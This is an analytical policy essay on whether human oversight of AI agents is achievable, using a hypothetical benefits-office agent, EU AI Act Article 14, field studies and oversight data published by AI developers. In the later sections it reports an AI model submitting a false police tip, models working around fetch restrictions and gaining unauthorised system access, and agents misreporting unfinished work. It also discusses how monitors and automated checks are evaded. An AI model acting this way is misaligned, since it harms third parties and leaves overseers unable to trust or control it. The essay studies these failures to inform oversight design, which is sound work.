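In a field experiment on lending, people and an algorithm together did better than either alone. Gaube and colleagues call this "synergy" and consider it more demanding than catching errors or taking over when a system fails. The researcher Tian Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The gains came from the few cases where loan officers corrected its mistakes. Officers who disagreed too often made the results worse, as expected from the arithmetic of false alarms.

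The researchers varied whether officers could see the main factors behind each recommendation. Officers who could see them did not disagree with the recommendations much more often, but they chose better when to disagree. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted. *The Power of Disagreement*, the paper on the experiment, identifies "algorithm self-contradiction" as the useful signal. At the benefits office, an agent might contradict itself by listing a very low income among its reasons for refusing income support.

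Lu's interview includes no sample size or count of corrected errors, so it is more useful for explaining how review can help than for estimating how much a benefits office could expect to gain from it.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company had let an AI decide alone for over two years before bringing loan officers back in 2023. Across 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, the average profit was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the AI. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

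The study is observational and could only estimate what each loan would have earned if made as the AI recommended. The officers also lent an average of 161,846 yuan, compared with the AI's recommended average of 126,947, and the difference in profit came mainly from loan size. Part of the gain may therefore reflect a greater willingness to lend rather than errors caught. Higher profit also doesn't mean that borrowers got fairer decisions.

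Evidence from investment advice is also fairly encouraging. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment with a large European savings bank, compared advice from an AI alone with advice from an AI and a human banker. The results contradicted the concern that bankers would override the AI inefficiently.

Reviewers may be less accurate than the system they check. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. The experiment compared underwriters with the algorithm and did not test them as reviewers, but it shows why a reviewer needs some advantage other than general experience.

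### What helps a reviewer?

Of the conditions these studies examine, extra information has the best evidence of helping human overseers. The Chinese loan officers spent about 30 minutes talking to each applicant and the employee handling the application. They added more value when their notes contained details the AI lacked, such as family support or the story behind a lawsuit, although the effect was small. *1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, reports another field experiment, at an Asian microloan company. People there decided better when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations, and this combination also reduced gender bias.

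Explanations alone are less reliable. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Explanations probably help most when the reviewer can check them against something else, such as the original payslips in the case of a benefits clerk. Green also sees promise in asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer, so that they have their own judgment to compare it with.

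The evidence that time matters is less direct. Chen and colleagues found that officers added less value during the busiest hours and on working days around national holidays. They attribute this to mental fatigue, though other things may also differ at those times. Neither hiring experiment varied how long people had, so they cannot show whether Wilson and colleagues' participants would have resisted the AI with 20 minutes instead of four. Still, a clerk with 14 seconds per claim would probably do worse than an officer with half an hour.

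Authority to override a machine helps some reviewers make better decisions but lets others do more harm. Chen and colleagues describe a 2020 field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta, who gave half of a group of lenders more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendations on trade credit. On average, the lenders with more freedom saw larger reductions in credit risk. The American judges also had full authority, and often used it badly. Some people may not use their authority. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they represented their employer's perspective and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines.

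The evidence for training overseers is weaker than its place in the rules might suggest. According to Green, training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but cannot eliminate it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) likewise reports inconsistent benefits from training and from showing how confident a system is. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before screening CVs. This seemed to make them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the job's stereotype, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. Making overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 of the AI Act envisages, is therefore unlikely to be enough.

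Feedback could plausibly help overseers, but it is largely untested in these studies. The professionals in Italy and Germany complained that they could not learn whether their decisions had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The closest evidence comes from the Chinese lender, which in July 2024 began explicitly judging officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Afterwards, extra information became more valuable and personal connections did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more damage. However, the lender changed officers' incentives, and telling them which of their corrections had been mistaken might work differently.

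### Testing the reviewer before relying on one

Green proposes that a public body should have to justify using an algorithm before it can rely on a person to oversee it. The body would write a report on whether the algorithm is suitable for the decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, suitability would depend on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

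If the plan included a human reviewer, the body would also need evidence that the person and the algorithm work well together. Green suggests running experiments with ordinary people, then with the staff who would do the job, and continuing to monitor after launch. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the report. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

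Part of the purpose is to stop organisations from using reviewers as an excuse. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the suppliers, who chose to introduce such a system, bore more responsibility than the officers who used it.

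The benefits office could test its clerks on 1,000 old claims with known answers, including 20 errors. But with only 20 errors in the test, a clerk who catches half of all errors in the long run could easily find anywhere from 6 to 14. Adding more errors would make the result more precise, but clerks who meet an error in every fifth file may become more alert than they are at work. The office would therefore also need to mix occasional test cases into the ordinary workload, without sending those decisions to claimants.

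One objection to Green's process is that it could delay useful software while officials keep making worse decisions that nobody has tested. The car loan experiment shows that such a delay can do harm. A fair test would measure the clerks alone, the agent alone, and the two together.

The results might support less human involvement. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone. Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

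## Which definitions can be met for AI agents?

The benefits office can halt its agent, offer appeals and make someone answerable for the agent's mistakes. If it has people approve every action the agent takes, it can't expect them to catch many errors. Other forms of oversight, such as approving final decisions or reviewing a sample afterwards, can work under certain conditions.

Most studies of human reviewers are about people who judge one output at a time, whereas the agent takes about 30 actions to decide a claim. A form of oversight counts as achievable here if an ordinary office could set it up today and expect it to serve its purpose. Appointing someone who can't do the job isn't enough, even if it would satisfy an inspector. The staffing figures assume each person reviews for seven hours a day.

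### Approving every action

If reviewers spent 20 seconds on each of the 60,000 daily actions, the work would take 333 hours a day. The office would need about 48 reviewers, each approving about 1,250 actions a day. Reviewing each claim would take ten minutes, and a clerk might be able to decide a simple claim by hand almost as quickly.

These reviewers might still miss most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic has studied this with Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which used to ask users for permission before acting by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

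Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on programming tasks. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer at the benefits office would reach 50 requests in the first 17 minutes of the day.

The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing in a disaster. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Clerks who know that a family's rent is at stake might be more attentive, at least for a while.

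In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests with an automated check by default. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. However, Anthropic sells the product, and it doesn't report how often the check or the testers blocked harmless commands. The check also missed 7% of the attacks that the AI safety company Apollo Research built to get past it, even after Anthropic had strengthened the check. But the difference between 14% and 89% is large, and a law that required a person to approve every action could make some agents more dangerous.

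With the automated check, the agent can carry on without anyone's approval, so there is no human in the loop. People write rules in advance and take over approvals when the check has blocked the agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Approving selected actions

Approval is more realistic when it is limited to a few important actions, as at Singapore's checkpoints. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that used its models and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the benefits agent would take 480 irreversible actions a day, and two or three reviewers could spend two minutes on each.

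The share at a benefits office is probably higher, because almost half of the actions in the study were for software engineering. If the agent sent one letter per claim, about ten reviewers would be needed to spend two minutes checking each letter. The office should also decide which types of action need approval rather than leave that to the agent, because an agent that misjudges a letter may also misjudge whether a person ought to see it.

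Another option is to have clerks approve a plan for each claim, such as "check the tax records, then ask the employer for the March payslip". Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. People seem to read plans more critically, although some users may have rejected plans because they had changed their minds.

The agent may not follow its plan, though. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approving a plan is a reliable safeguard only if separate software stops the agent when it departs from the plan.

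### Approving final decisions

At five minutes each, the 2,000 daily decisions would take about 24 clerks. (The earlier figure of 21 was based on an eight-hour day without breaks.) If clerks decided only the 500 or so claims that the agent would refuse, six would be enough.

In five minutes, a clerk can read a summary and check the main figures against the payslips, but can't retrace the agent's work, because that would leave ten seconds for each of the 30 actions. If the agent opened a neighbour's tax record by mistake and then found the right one, the clerk would probably never know. Any letters would already have gone out by then, so the office would still want checkpoints for a few earlier actions.

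Clerks can do this job if they have enough time, access to the original documents and the ability to judge a claim themselves. Money can buy the time and access, but clerks may lose that ability as the agent takes over the work.

### Do overseers keep their skills?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents erode the abilities that oversight depends on. Their argument extends Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" to AI agents. For example, a clerk who has decided claims for ten years may know that income in a holiday month often looks too high. After two years of approving an agent's work, the same clerk will have studied far fewer payslips, and a new recruit may never have learned to read them properly.

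They cite studies that link heavy use of AI and automation to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. One study describes software developers who became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review. They also point out that the user of an agent has several jobs at once. For example, a clerk who wants to clear the day's claims must also grant permissions, judge accuracy and foresee side effects. People in this position develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention.

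Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread through training. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so if tired overseers approve bad work, later models may learn from those approvals.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or from people's own accounts. The evidence makes skill loss plausible but doesn't establish how quickly benefits clerks would lose their skills.

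Anthropic's usage data are more mixed. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for problems.

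That may be right, but an interruption doesn't always mean that someone caught an error. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more skilled from the start. People took some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications without access to any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

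To preserve skills, Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and designing software that makes them stop and think at important moments. The benefits office could also have each clerk spend half a day a week deciding claims without the agent. That would take two or three extra clerks. A manager might be tempted to cut them, because in the short term the office would clear just as many claims without them.

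### Understanding and monitoring

The agent takes about two actions a second over an eight-hour day. A supervisor can't follow each one, but can watch summary figures, such as the share of claims refused each hour, and respond to alerts. If software flagged 2% of claims, one supervisor could spend ten minutes on each of the day's 40 alerts, but would still depend on the software to flag the right claims.

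An agent's own records aren't always reliable. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give reasons that did not drive their actions, or file reports that conceal failures. If an agent logs that it wrote to an employer, the supervisor should be able to confirm this in the office's record of outgoing post. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

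Agents sometimes ask for help, which makes monitoring easier. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but it cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. An agent that is confident in a wrong answer about holiday pay, for example, will not ask for help.

A supervisor can gain some of the understanding that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for. Tests can show that the agent often gets irregular incomes wrong, even if the supervisor doesn't know what happens inside the model. But nobody today can reliably determine why the agent took a particular action.

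### Halting the agent

OpenAI has built a central stop system for its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, the system tracks the models running there and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In 35 seconds, the benefits agent would take about 73 more actions and decide two more claims.

The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene, and reaching that decision can take much longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to confirm that a security alert is a false alarm. The benefits agent could decide 125 claims in those 30 minutes.

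OpenAI halts the process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. In design B, the agent carries on if its supervisor falls asleep. Under OpenAI's rule, it would stop half an hour after an alert, but it would still carry on if no alert went off.

Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. A benefits office that copied this design would lose its agent whenever the stop system broke down, and up to 2,000 people a day would have to wait. For most claims a short delay is better than a day of unsupervised decisions, but the office would need clerks for emergency payments.

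Halting an agent is therefore possible if the stop works from outside the agent and doesn't rely on it to obey. The office would have to test this with its supplier, because OpenAI built Control Room for its own infrastructure.

### Undoing what it did

If the agent starts at 9 a.m. and the supervisor halts it at noon over the holiday pay mistake, it will already have decided about 750 claims. Halting it prevents the agent from repeating the mistake that afternoon but does not correct the decisions it has already made.

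The AI Act's stop button must bring a system to a halt "in a safe state". For an industrial saw, this mostly means that the blade stops turning. A benefits system can do harm by standing still, because people need its payments to buy food. A safe state for the benefits agent would probably mean that:

- no new decisions, letters or payments go out;
- regular payments that the office has already approved continue;
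- staff know how far the agent got with each unfinished claim and take over the urgent ones.

Whether the office can undo a payment depends on how far the payment has got. The office can cancel a payment that is still in its own system, and may be able to recall one it has just sent to the bank. Once the money has reached the claimant, the office can only ask for it back. If the agent overpaid 40 people by €300 each, the mistake cost €12,000, but recovering the money from people who have already spent it on rent could do more harm than the loss. A person should decide whether to recover it, and the safe state may be to leave the payments alone for now.

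The office could make more mistakes reversible by holding back every decision until the evening. A halt at noon would then stop all 750 decisions before they took effect. Claimants would wait up to a day longer, which seems reasonable for most of them. The delay wouldn't help with letters the agent sends to employers along the way, unless the office held those back too.

### Setting limits in advance

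An office that can't check every action can restrict the agent before it starts work. Baum and Laux had only suggested this anticipatory oversight for agents, and Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) work it out in detail in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that approving each action defeats the purpose of using an agent, and that looking for patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent some harms.

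They give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings. It has a good reason each time, such as a full calendar. Over a week, though, most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The researcher considers supervising them an important duty, but someone who approved the refusals one at a time might never notice the pattern. The benefits agent could do something similar by asking for an extra document whenever a claimant's income is irregular. Each request would be reasonable, but cleaners and delivery drivers would wait weeks longer than office workers.

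Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write a "normative agenda", which sets out the conditions under which the agent may act. It has four kinds of content. For the benefits agent, these might be:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Decide housing claims correctly and within ten days |
| Authorisation boundaries | Open tax records only for people in the claimant's household |
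| Considerations | Don't make people with irregular incomes wait much longer than others |
| Escalation triggers | Hand over a claim if the records conflict, and pause if refusals double |

The agent then works within this agenda, and people inspect the results and revise the agenda. When they inspect the results, they also discover what they forgot to write down. For example, the research leader might realise how much student meetings matter only after seeing a week of refusals. The escalation triggers bring in a person during the work, so this form of oversight supplements real-time supervision but doesn't replace it.

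For this to work, the technology must have three properties. People must be able to express reasons and exceptions as well as rigid rules (articulability). They must be able to compare what the agent did with the agenda (inspectability). Their revisions must take effect reliably and soon enough to matter (modifiability).

### Does this satisfy Article 14?

Baum and colleagues match these properties to the abilities that Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires:

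| Overseers must be able to | Matching property |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Inspectability |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | None |
| (c) Interpret its output | Articulability |
| (d) Override or reverse its output | Modifiability, with technical barriers and handovers to a person |
| (e) Intervene or stop it | The same as for (d) |

The match is closest for point (a). It is weaker for (d) and (e), because changing a rule doesn't reverse an earlier refusal. Point (d) applies "in any particular situation", so an overseer needs power over individual cases as well as over the rules. The handovers and the stop button would provide most of that power. Point (b) is missing, and it matters too because a person who inspects the agent's logs can trust them too readily.

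Baum and colleagues think Article 26 could make the deployer responsible for writing the agenda, while the provider would have to build an agent that can follow one. They leave open whether writing an agenda could count as a "substantial modification" of the system. If it did, a benefits office that wrote an agenda for its agent might take on the provider's duties.

### What limits miss

The main objection to limits set in advance is that nobody can foresee every case. In July 2026, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide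 Tip* (2026).

The model came to a page about an unsolved murder and filled in a police tip form. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website contained no description. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

Baum and colleagues would answer that people should revise the agenda after such a case, which prevents the next false tip but not the first. Escalation triggers for unfamiliar situations might have helped, if the agent or its software had recognised this one as unfamiliar.

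A stricter approach is to list what the agent may do and block everything else. A rule that allowed the model only to read pages and follow links would have prevented the tip. It would also have made the exercise less useful, since many web tasks involve forms. A benefits agent does a narrower job, so the office could probably list every permitted action. Even then, the agent could misuse a permitted action, for example by mentioning a claimant's illness in a letter to an employer.

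People may also set limits too loosely. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules were so broad that the agent could run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

Agents can also get around limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to avoid restrictions in its tool for fetching web pages, and working around barriers to data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but they show why developers combine safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, for instance, lists isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring together.

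Baum and colleagues conclude that current agents don't meet their three requirements in any demanding sense. They cite a test in which researchers attacked working agents and found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. They argue that if effective oversight of high-risk agents depends on meeting these requirements, organisations should postpone using those agents.

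This conclusion seems too strong if applied to every limit a benefits office might want. The office could enforce fixed limits today. For example, ordinary software can stop the agent from opening the tax records of people outside a claimant's household, whatever the agent intends. The case for waiting is stronger for a general instruction about fairness, because the office couldn't rely on the agent to weigh it correctly in every claim. Baum and colleagues also warn that a well-written agenda and tidy inspection records can create an illusion of control if nobody acts on what the inspections find.

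### Reviewing afterwards

Reviewing 5% of the day's decisions means checking 100 claims. At five minutes each, this would take just over eight hours, so the office would need slightly more than one reviewer. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in the sample is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

On the other 37% of days, the sample would contain no errors, even though about 20 claimants had typically received a wrong decision. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who recognised only half of them would find an error on about 39% of days.

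The sample becomes more informative over time. Over a five-day week, it would contain at least one error more than 99% of the time. If the agent's error rate doubled to 2%, the reviewer would expect to find about 40 errors in 20 working days instead of 20, which would be hard to miss. The office can therefore use sampling to detect whether its agent is getting worse, but sampling catches the error for only about one of the 20 claimants wronged each day.

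Sampling is poorly suited to catching rare and serious actions. If the agent sent one disastrous letter in a day, a 5% sample of that day's actions would have a one in 20 chance of including it. To find such cases, the office has to search all of its records for warning signs.

That search can take months. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false murder tip on 18 July. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, more than two months later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable.

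A reviewer can also miss incidents by overlooking some of the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had internet access because the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 records of the models' work. It had overlooked another set of records, and found the fourth case only in August, seven months after it happened, while preparing material for an outside evaluator.

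Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter selected. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. At one minute per record, reviewing those 9.2 million would have taken about 100 people a full year. Review on this scale is possible only if software does most of the reading, and a model that reviews similar models may share their blind spots.

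Later review is therefore achievable if its purpose is to measure errors and improve the agent. The office must keep complete records and know where they are. Review can't reliably protect the person affected by a particular mistake.

### Appealing against an agent

If each appeal took half an hour, about three clerks could handle 40 a day. Even if one claimant in ten appealed, the office would need about 14 clerks, compared with the 48 people needed to approve actions.

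An appeal also works when nobody can explain the agent's behaviour. The reviewer can read the payslips and decide the claim again without knowing why the agent counted holiday pay as regular income. Similarly, Baum and colleagues think people keep the right to an answer even if the person in charge can't reconstruct what the agent considered. The claimant still needs to know which income figure the office used, but ordinary software can record that.

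Baum and colleagues add that, to have a real chance to object, affected people need a recognised right to complain and the resources to use it, as well as readable records. The right to complain is a particular problem with agents because their intermediate actions can harm people who have no decision to appeal. For example, the agent might correctly approve a claim but tell the claimant's employer about it without good reason. An ordinary benefits appeal wouldn't help because the claim was approved. The office would need a separate complaints process for the agent's intermediate actions.

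Appeals against an agent's final decisions are achievable now if claimants receive notice and usable reasons, and if the reviewer can change the result. Complaints about its other actions are harder because people often won't know the actions took place.

### Who answers for the agent?

Assigning responsibility is the easiest requirement to extend to agents, because a legislature can make a benefits office liable for its agent's actions, no matter how many the agent takes.

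Baum and colleagues argue that it is fair to hold people responsible for something they could neither foresee nor control, because whoever uses an agent had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. That person must therefore answer for harm within the scope of their role, in the sense of explaining and justifying what happened, even if they did nothing wrong. Whether they also deserve blame depends on how well they set the limits, inspected the results and made corrections.

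On this view, the provider is also answerable if a design fault makes an agent ignore a well-written agenda. The provider and the user would each have to answer for the whole harm, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to divide between them. This avoids leaving nobody responsible, but it does not settle who must pay compensation, and a claimant could still spend months writing to two organisations that each refer the matter to the other.

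The account covers a single person who supervises one or more agents. Baum and colleagues say it would need more work to cover institutions, several people who share oversight, or agents that negotiate with one another. A benefits office is an institution, but the law already holds public bodies liable for their employees' mistakes and could do the same for agents. A chain of agents is more difficult. If the benefits agent relied on a wrong figure from the tax authority's agent, the two bodies would need records good enough to show where the error began.

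### Verdicts

| Form of oversight | Staff needed in the example | Verdict | Main condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 48 reviewers | Not achievable today | People miss most dangerous actions after many routine approvals |
| Approving selected actions | 2 to 10 reviewers | Achievable under conditions | The office chooses the types of action, and software makes the agent wait |
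| Approving final decisions | 24 clerks, or 6 for refusals only | Achievable under conditions | Clerks have time, original documents and regular practice |
| Monitoring results | 1 supervisor for 40 alerts a day | Achievable under conditions | The supervisor has records that don't come from the agent |
| Understanding why the agent took an action | No number is enough | Not achievable reliably today | The agent's account of its reasons may be wrong |
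| Halting the agent | 1 supervisor | Achievable | The stop works without the agent's co-operation |
| Undoing its actions | Depends on the mistake | Achievable under conditions | The office holds back decisions, letters and payments long enough to cancel them |
| Enforcing fixed limits | A small team to write and revise them | Achievable | Separate software blocks everything outside the limits |
| Having the agent follow general values | A small team to inspect and revise | Not achievable reliably today | The agent may apply them wrongly in unforeseen cases |
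| Reviewing a 5% sample | Just over 1 reviewer | Achievable under conditions | The aim is to improve the agent, not to protect each claimant |
| Appealing against a decision | 3 clerks for 40 appeals a day | Achievable | Claimants receive notice and reasons, and the reviewer can change the result |
| Complaining about other actions | Depends on the number of complaints | Achievable under conditions | People find out what the agent did |
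| Attribution of responsibility | None for review | Achievable | The law names who must answer, and records show what happened |

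## What follows from the disagreement?

Few effects of the disagreement are documented so far, partly because the EU's oversight duties don't apply until December 2027. Standards bodies are writing the detail that lawmakers left out, and a Dutch court has found that one company's human review was little more than symbolic. Most claims about how companies will handle the different rules, and who will be blamed when an agent fails, are still predictions.

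### One product, four countries

Suppose a software company sells the benefits agent to offices in an EU country, the UK, Canada and South Korea, each handling 2,000 claims a day. The company could build one version that meets the strictest rule and use it everywhere, or keep a separate version for each country.

The rules require different things, so no single one is the strictest. Canada requires a person to make the final decision at Level III, while the EU requires someone who can stop the system. Building a system to the strictest standard would therefore mean combining the requirements.

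The table shows roughly the minimum staff each office would need if no statute in the EU country authorises automated decisions, the British claims involve no sensitive data, and each office needs three clerks to hear 40 appeals a day.

| Office | Who decides a claim | Minimum staff |
|---|---|---|
| EU country, from December 2027 | A clerk, while a supervisor can halt the agent | 28 |
| Canada, Level III | A clerk | 27 |
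| South Korea | The agent, under a supervisor | 4 |
| United Kingdom | The agent | 3 |

The four offices need 62 people between them. If they all copied the EU office, they would need 112.

The software costs about the same to develop however many offices use it. The company would therefore probably build one product with an approval step, a stop button, good records and a channel for appeals, and let each office choose its settings. But if an office in the EU country switched off the approval step to clear a backlog, it would be making automated decisions that no statute allows. Under Article 14, providers must consider foreseeable misuse, so the company might lock that setting for its EU customers.

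There seems to be little public evidence of how firms handle differences in oversight rules. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the regulation's main data rights to its consumer customers worldwide. Facebook instead changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which kept them out of the GDPR's reach. Letting one more customer download their data costs very little, but each human review adds to a firm's costs, so firms have less reason to offer human review where the law doesn't require it.

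*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, does not amount to compliance with the AI Act. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, while the Act requires an assessment of each high-risk system.

### How a standard could settle Article 14

CEN and CENELEC, which develop European technical standards, may largely decide what "effective" oversight in Article 14 means in practice. Once the European Commission cites one of their standards in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it can claim a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers.

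According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), the presumption shifts the burden of evidence but does not remove the duty to comply. If the agent's supplier had followed a cited standard on oversight, an inspector who thought the stop button was inadequate would have to show why. Without the standard, the supplier would have to justify its own design.

According to the European Commission's request for the standards, the presumption applies only to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. It therefore covers the provider's duties under Article 14 but not the deployer's under Article 26. Even if a benefits office's supplier had followed the standard fully, the office would still have to justify assigning 2,000 claims to one supervisor.

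Manheim and Homewood are worried that the Act leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight. How much attention a rejected claimant deserves is a political question as well as a technical one, and engineers on a committee have no mandate from voters to answer it. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* is part of an inquiry into how the Commission adopts AI standards. The process is partly open, since national standards bodies invite comments on drafts and the consumer organisation ANEC helped with the first standard.

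### Where the drafts stand

That first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it (Digital Policy Alert). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions human oversight as one of the standard's subjects. But a standard on how a company manages its work is unlikely to settle whether a particular screen or stop button is good enough.

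The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. It was originally part of a joint document on logging, transparency and oversight, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes as covering autonomous multi-step systems. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the separate draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

The table of contents lists three categories of oversight measure:

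- retrospective review;
- intervention triggered by an alert;
- continuous monitoring.

None of the draft's three categories consists of approving every decision, although the draft has a separate section on reviewing biometric matches. If the final version keeps these categories, it will support Baum and Laux's reading that Article 14 requires a person who can intervene. It would also give some recognition to a team that reads the benefits agent's logs every Friday, even though it is doubtful whether that team's work counts as oversight under Article 14.

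Other headings in the draft deal with the time available to react, overloaded overseers, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Another section covers testing for automation bias, which goes further than making people aware of it. Much will depend on the thresholds, because a test that the supplier could pass even if half its overseers approved obvious errors would change little at the benefits office.

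*AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the same draft from the British standards body BSI, says the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. But the draft also includes a section on measures that deployers carry out, with limits on the remaining risk. This might stop a supplier from shipping an agent with weak safeguards and telling the office to check everything by hand.

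ISO/IEC's international draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) defines the term more broadly, as "human control and monitoring of AI systems", which combines the two things that Manheim and Homewood want to separate. The draft applies throughout a system's life cycle, so limits set before launch fit more easily under it than under Article 14, which concerns the period of use. It builds on ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which covers observing a system's state and transferring control.

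National bodies began a 12-week vote on the international draft on 24 November 2025. The finished document will still be guidance, and it won't give a presumption of conformity unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard. The software company might therefore follow the international definition in Canada and South Korea, and the European one in the EU.

Work on the European technical standards is late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed it up (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The Commission is also drafting fallback guidelines, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published its own recommendations on human oversight to help companies in the meantime.

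### Will contracts fill the gap?

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, predicts that until late 2027 contracts will determine whether human oversight is real, if anything does. A buyer can't tell from an agent's output whether anyone could have overruled the agent. But if the benefits office bought supervision along with the agent, the supplier could promise to pay several times the office's loss whenever the supervision failed. A supplier with untrained staff would find that promise too expensive.

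Courts may not enforce such a promise. Under English law, a payment far larger than the loss is enforceable only if it protects a legitimate interest of the buyer, and the paper's author knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skills as such an interest. The prediction also rests on a mathematical model whose main values are calibrated from legal sources, not estimated from actual contracts. And the contract would compensate the office but not a claimant who lost a month's rent, because the claimant is not a party to it.

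### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person similarly protects the system's reputation and the organisation that built or bought it.

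One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident, but it also criticised the operators' training and the design of the control room. A more recent example, involving AI, is the Detroit police chief who blamed investigators for a wrongful arrest.

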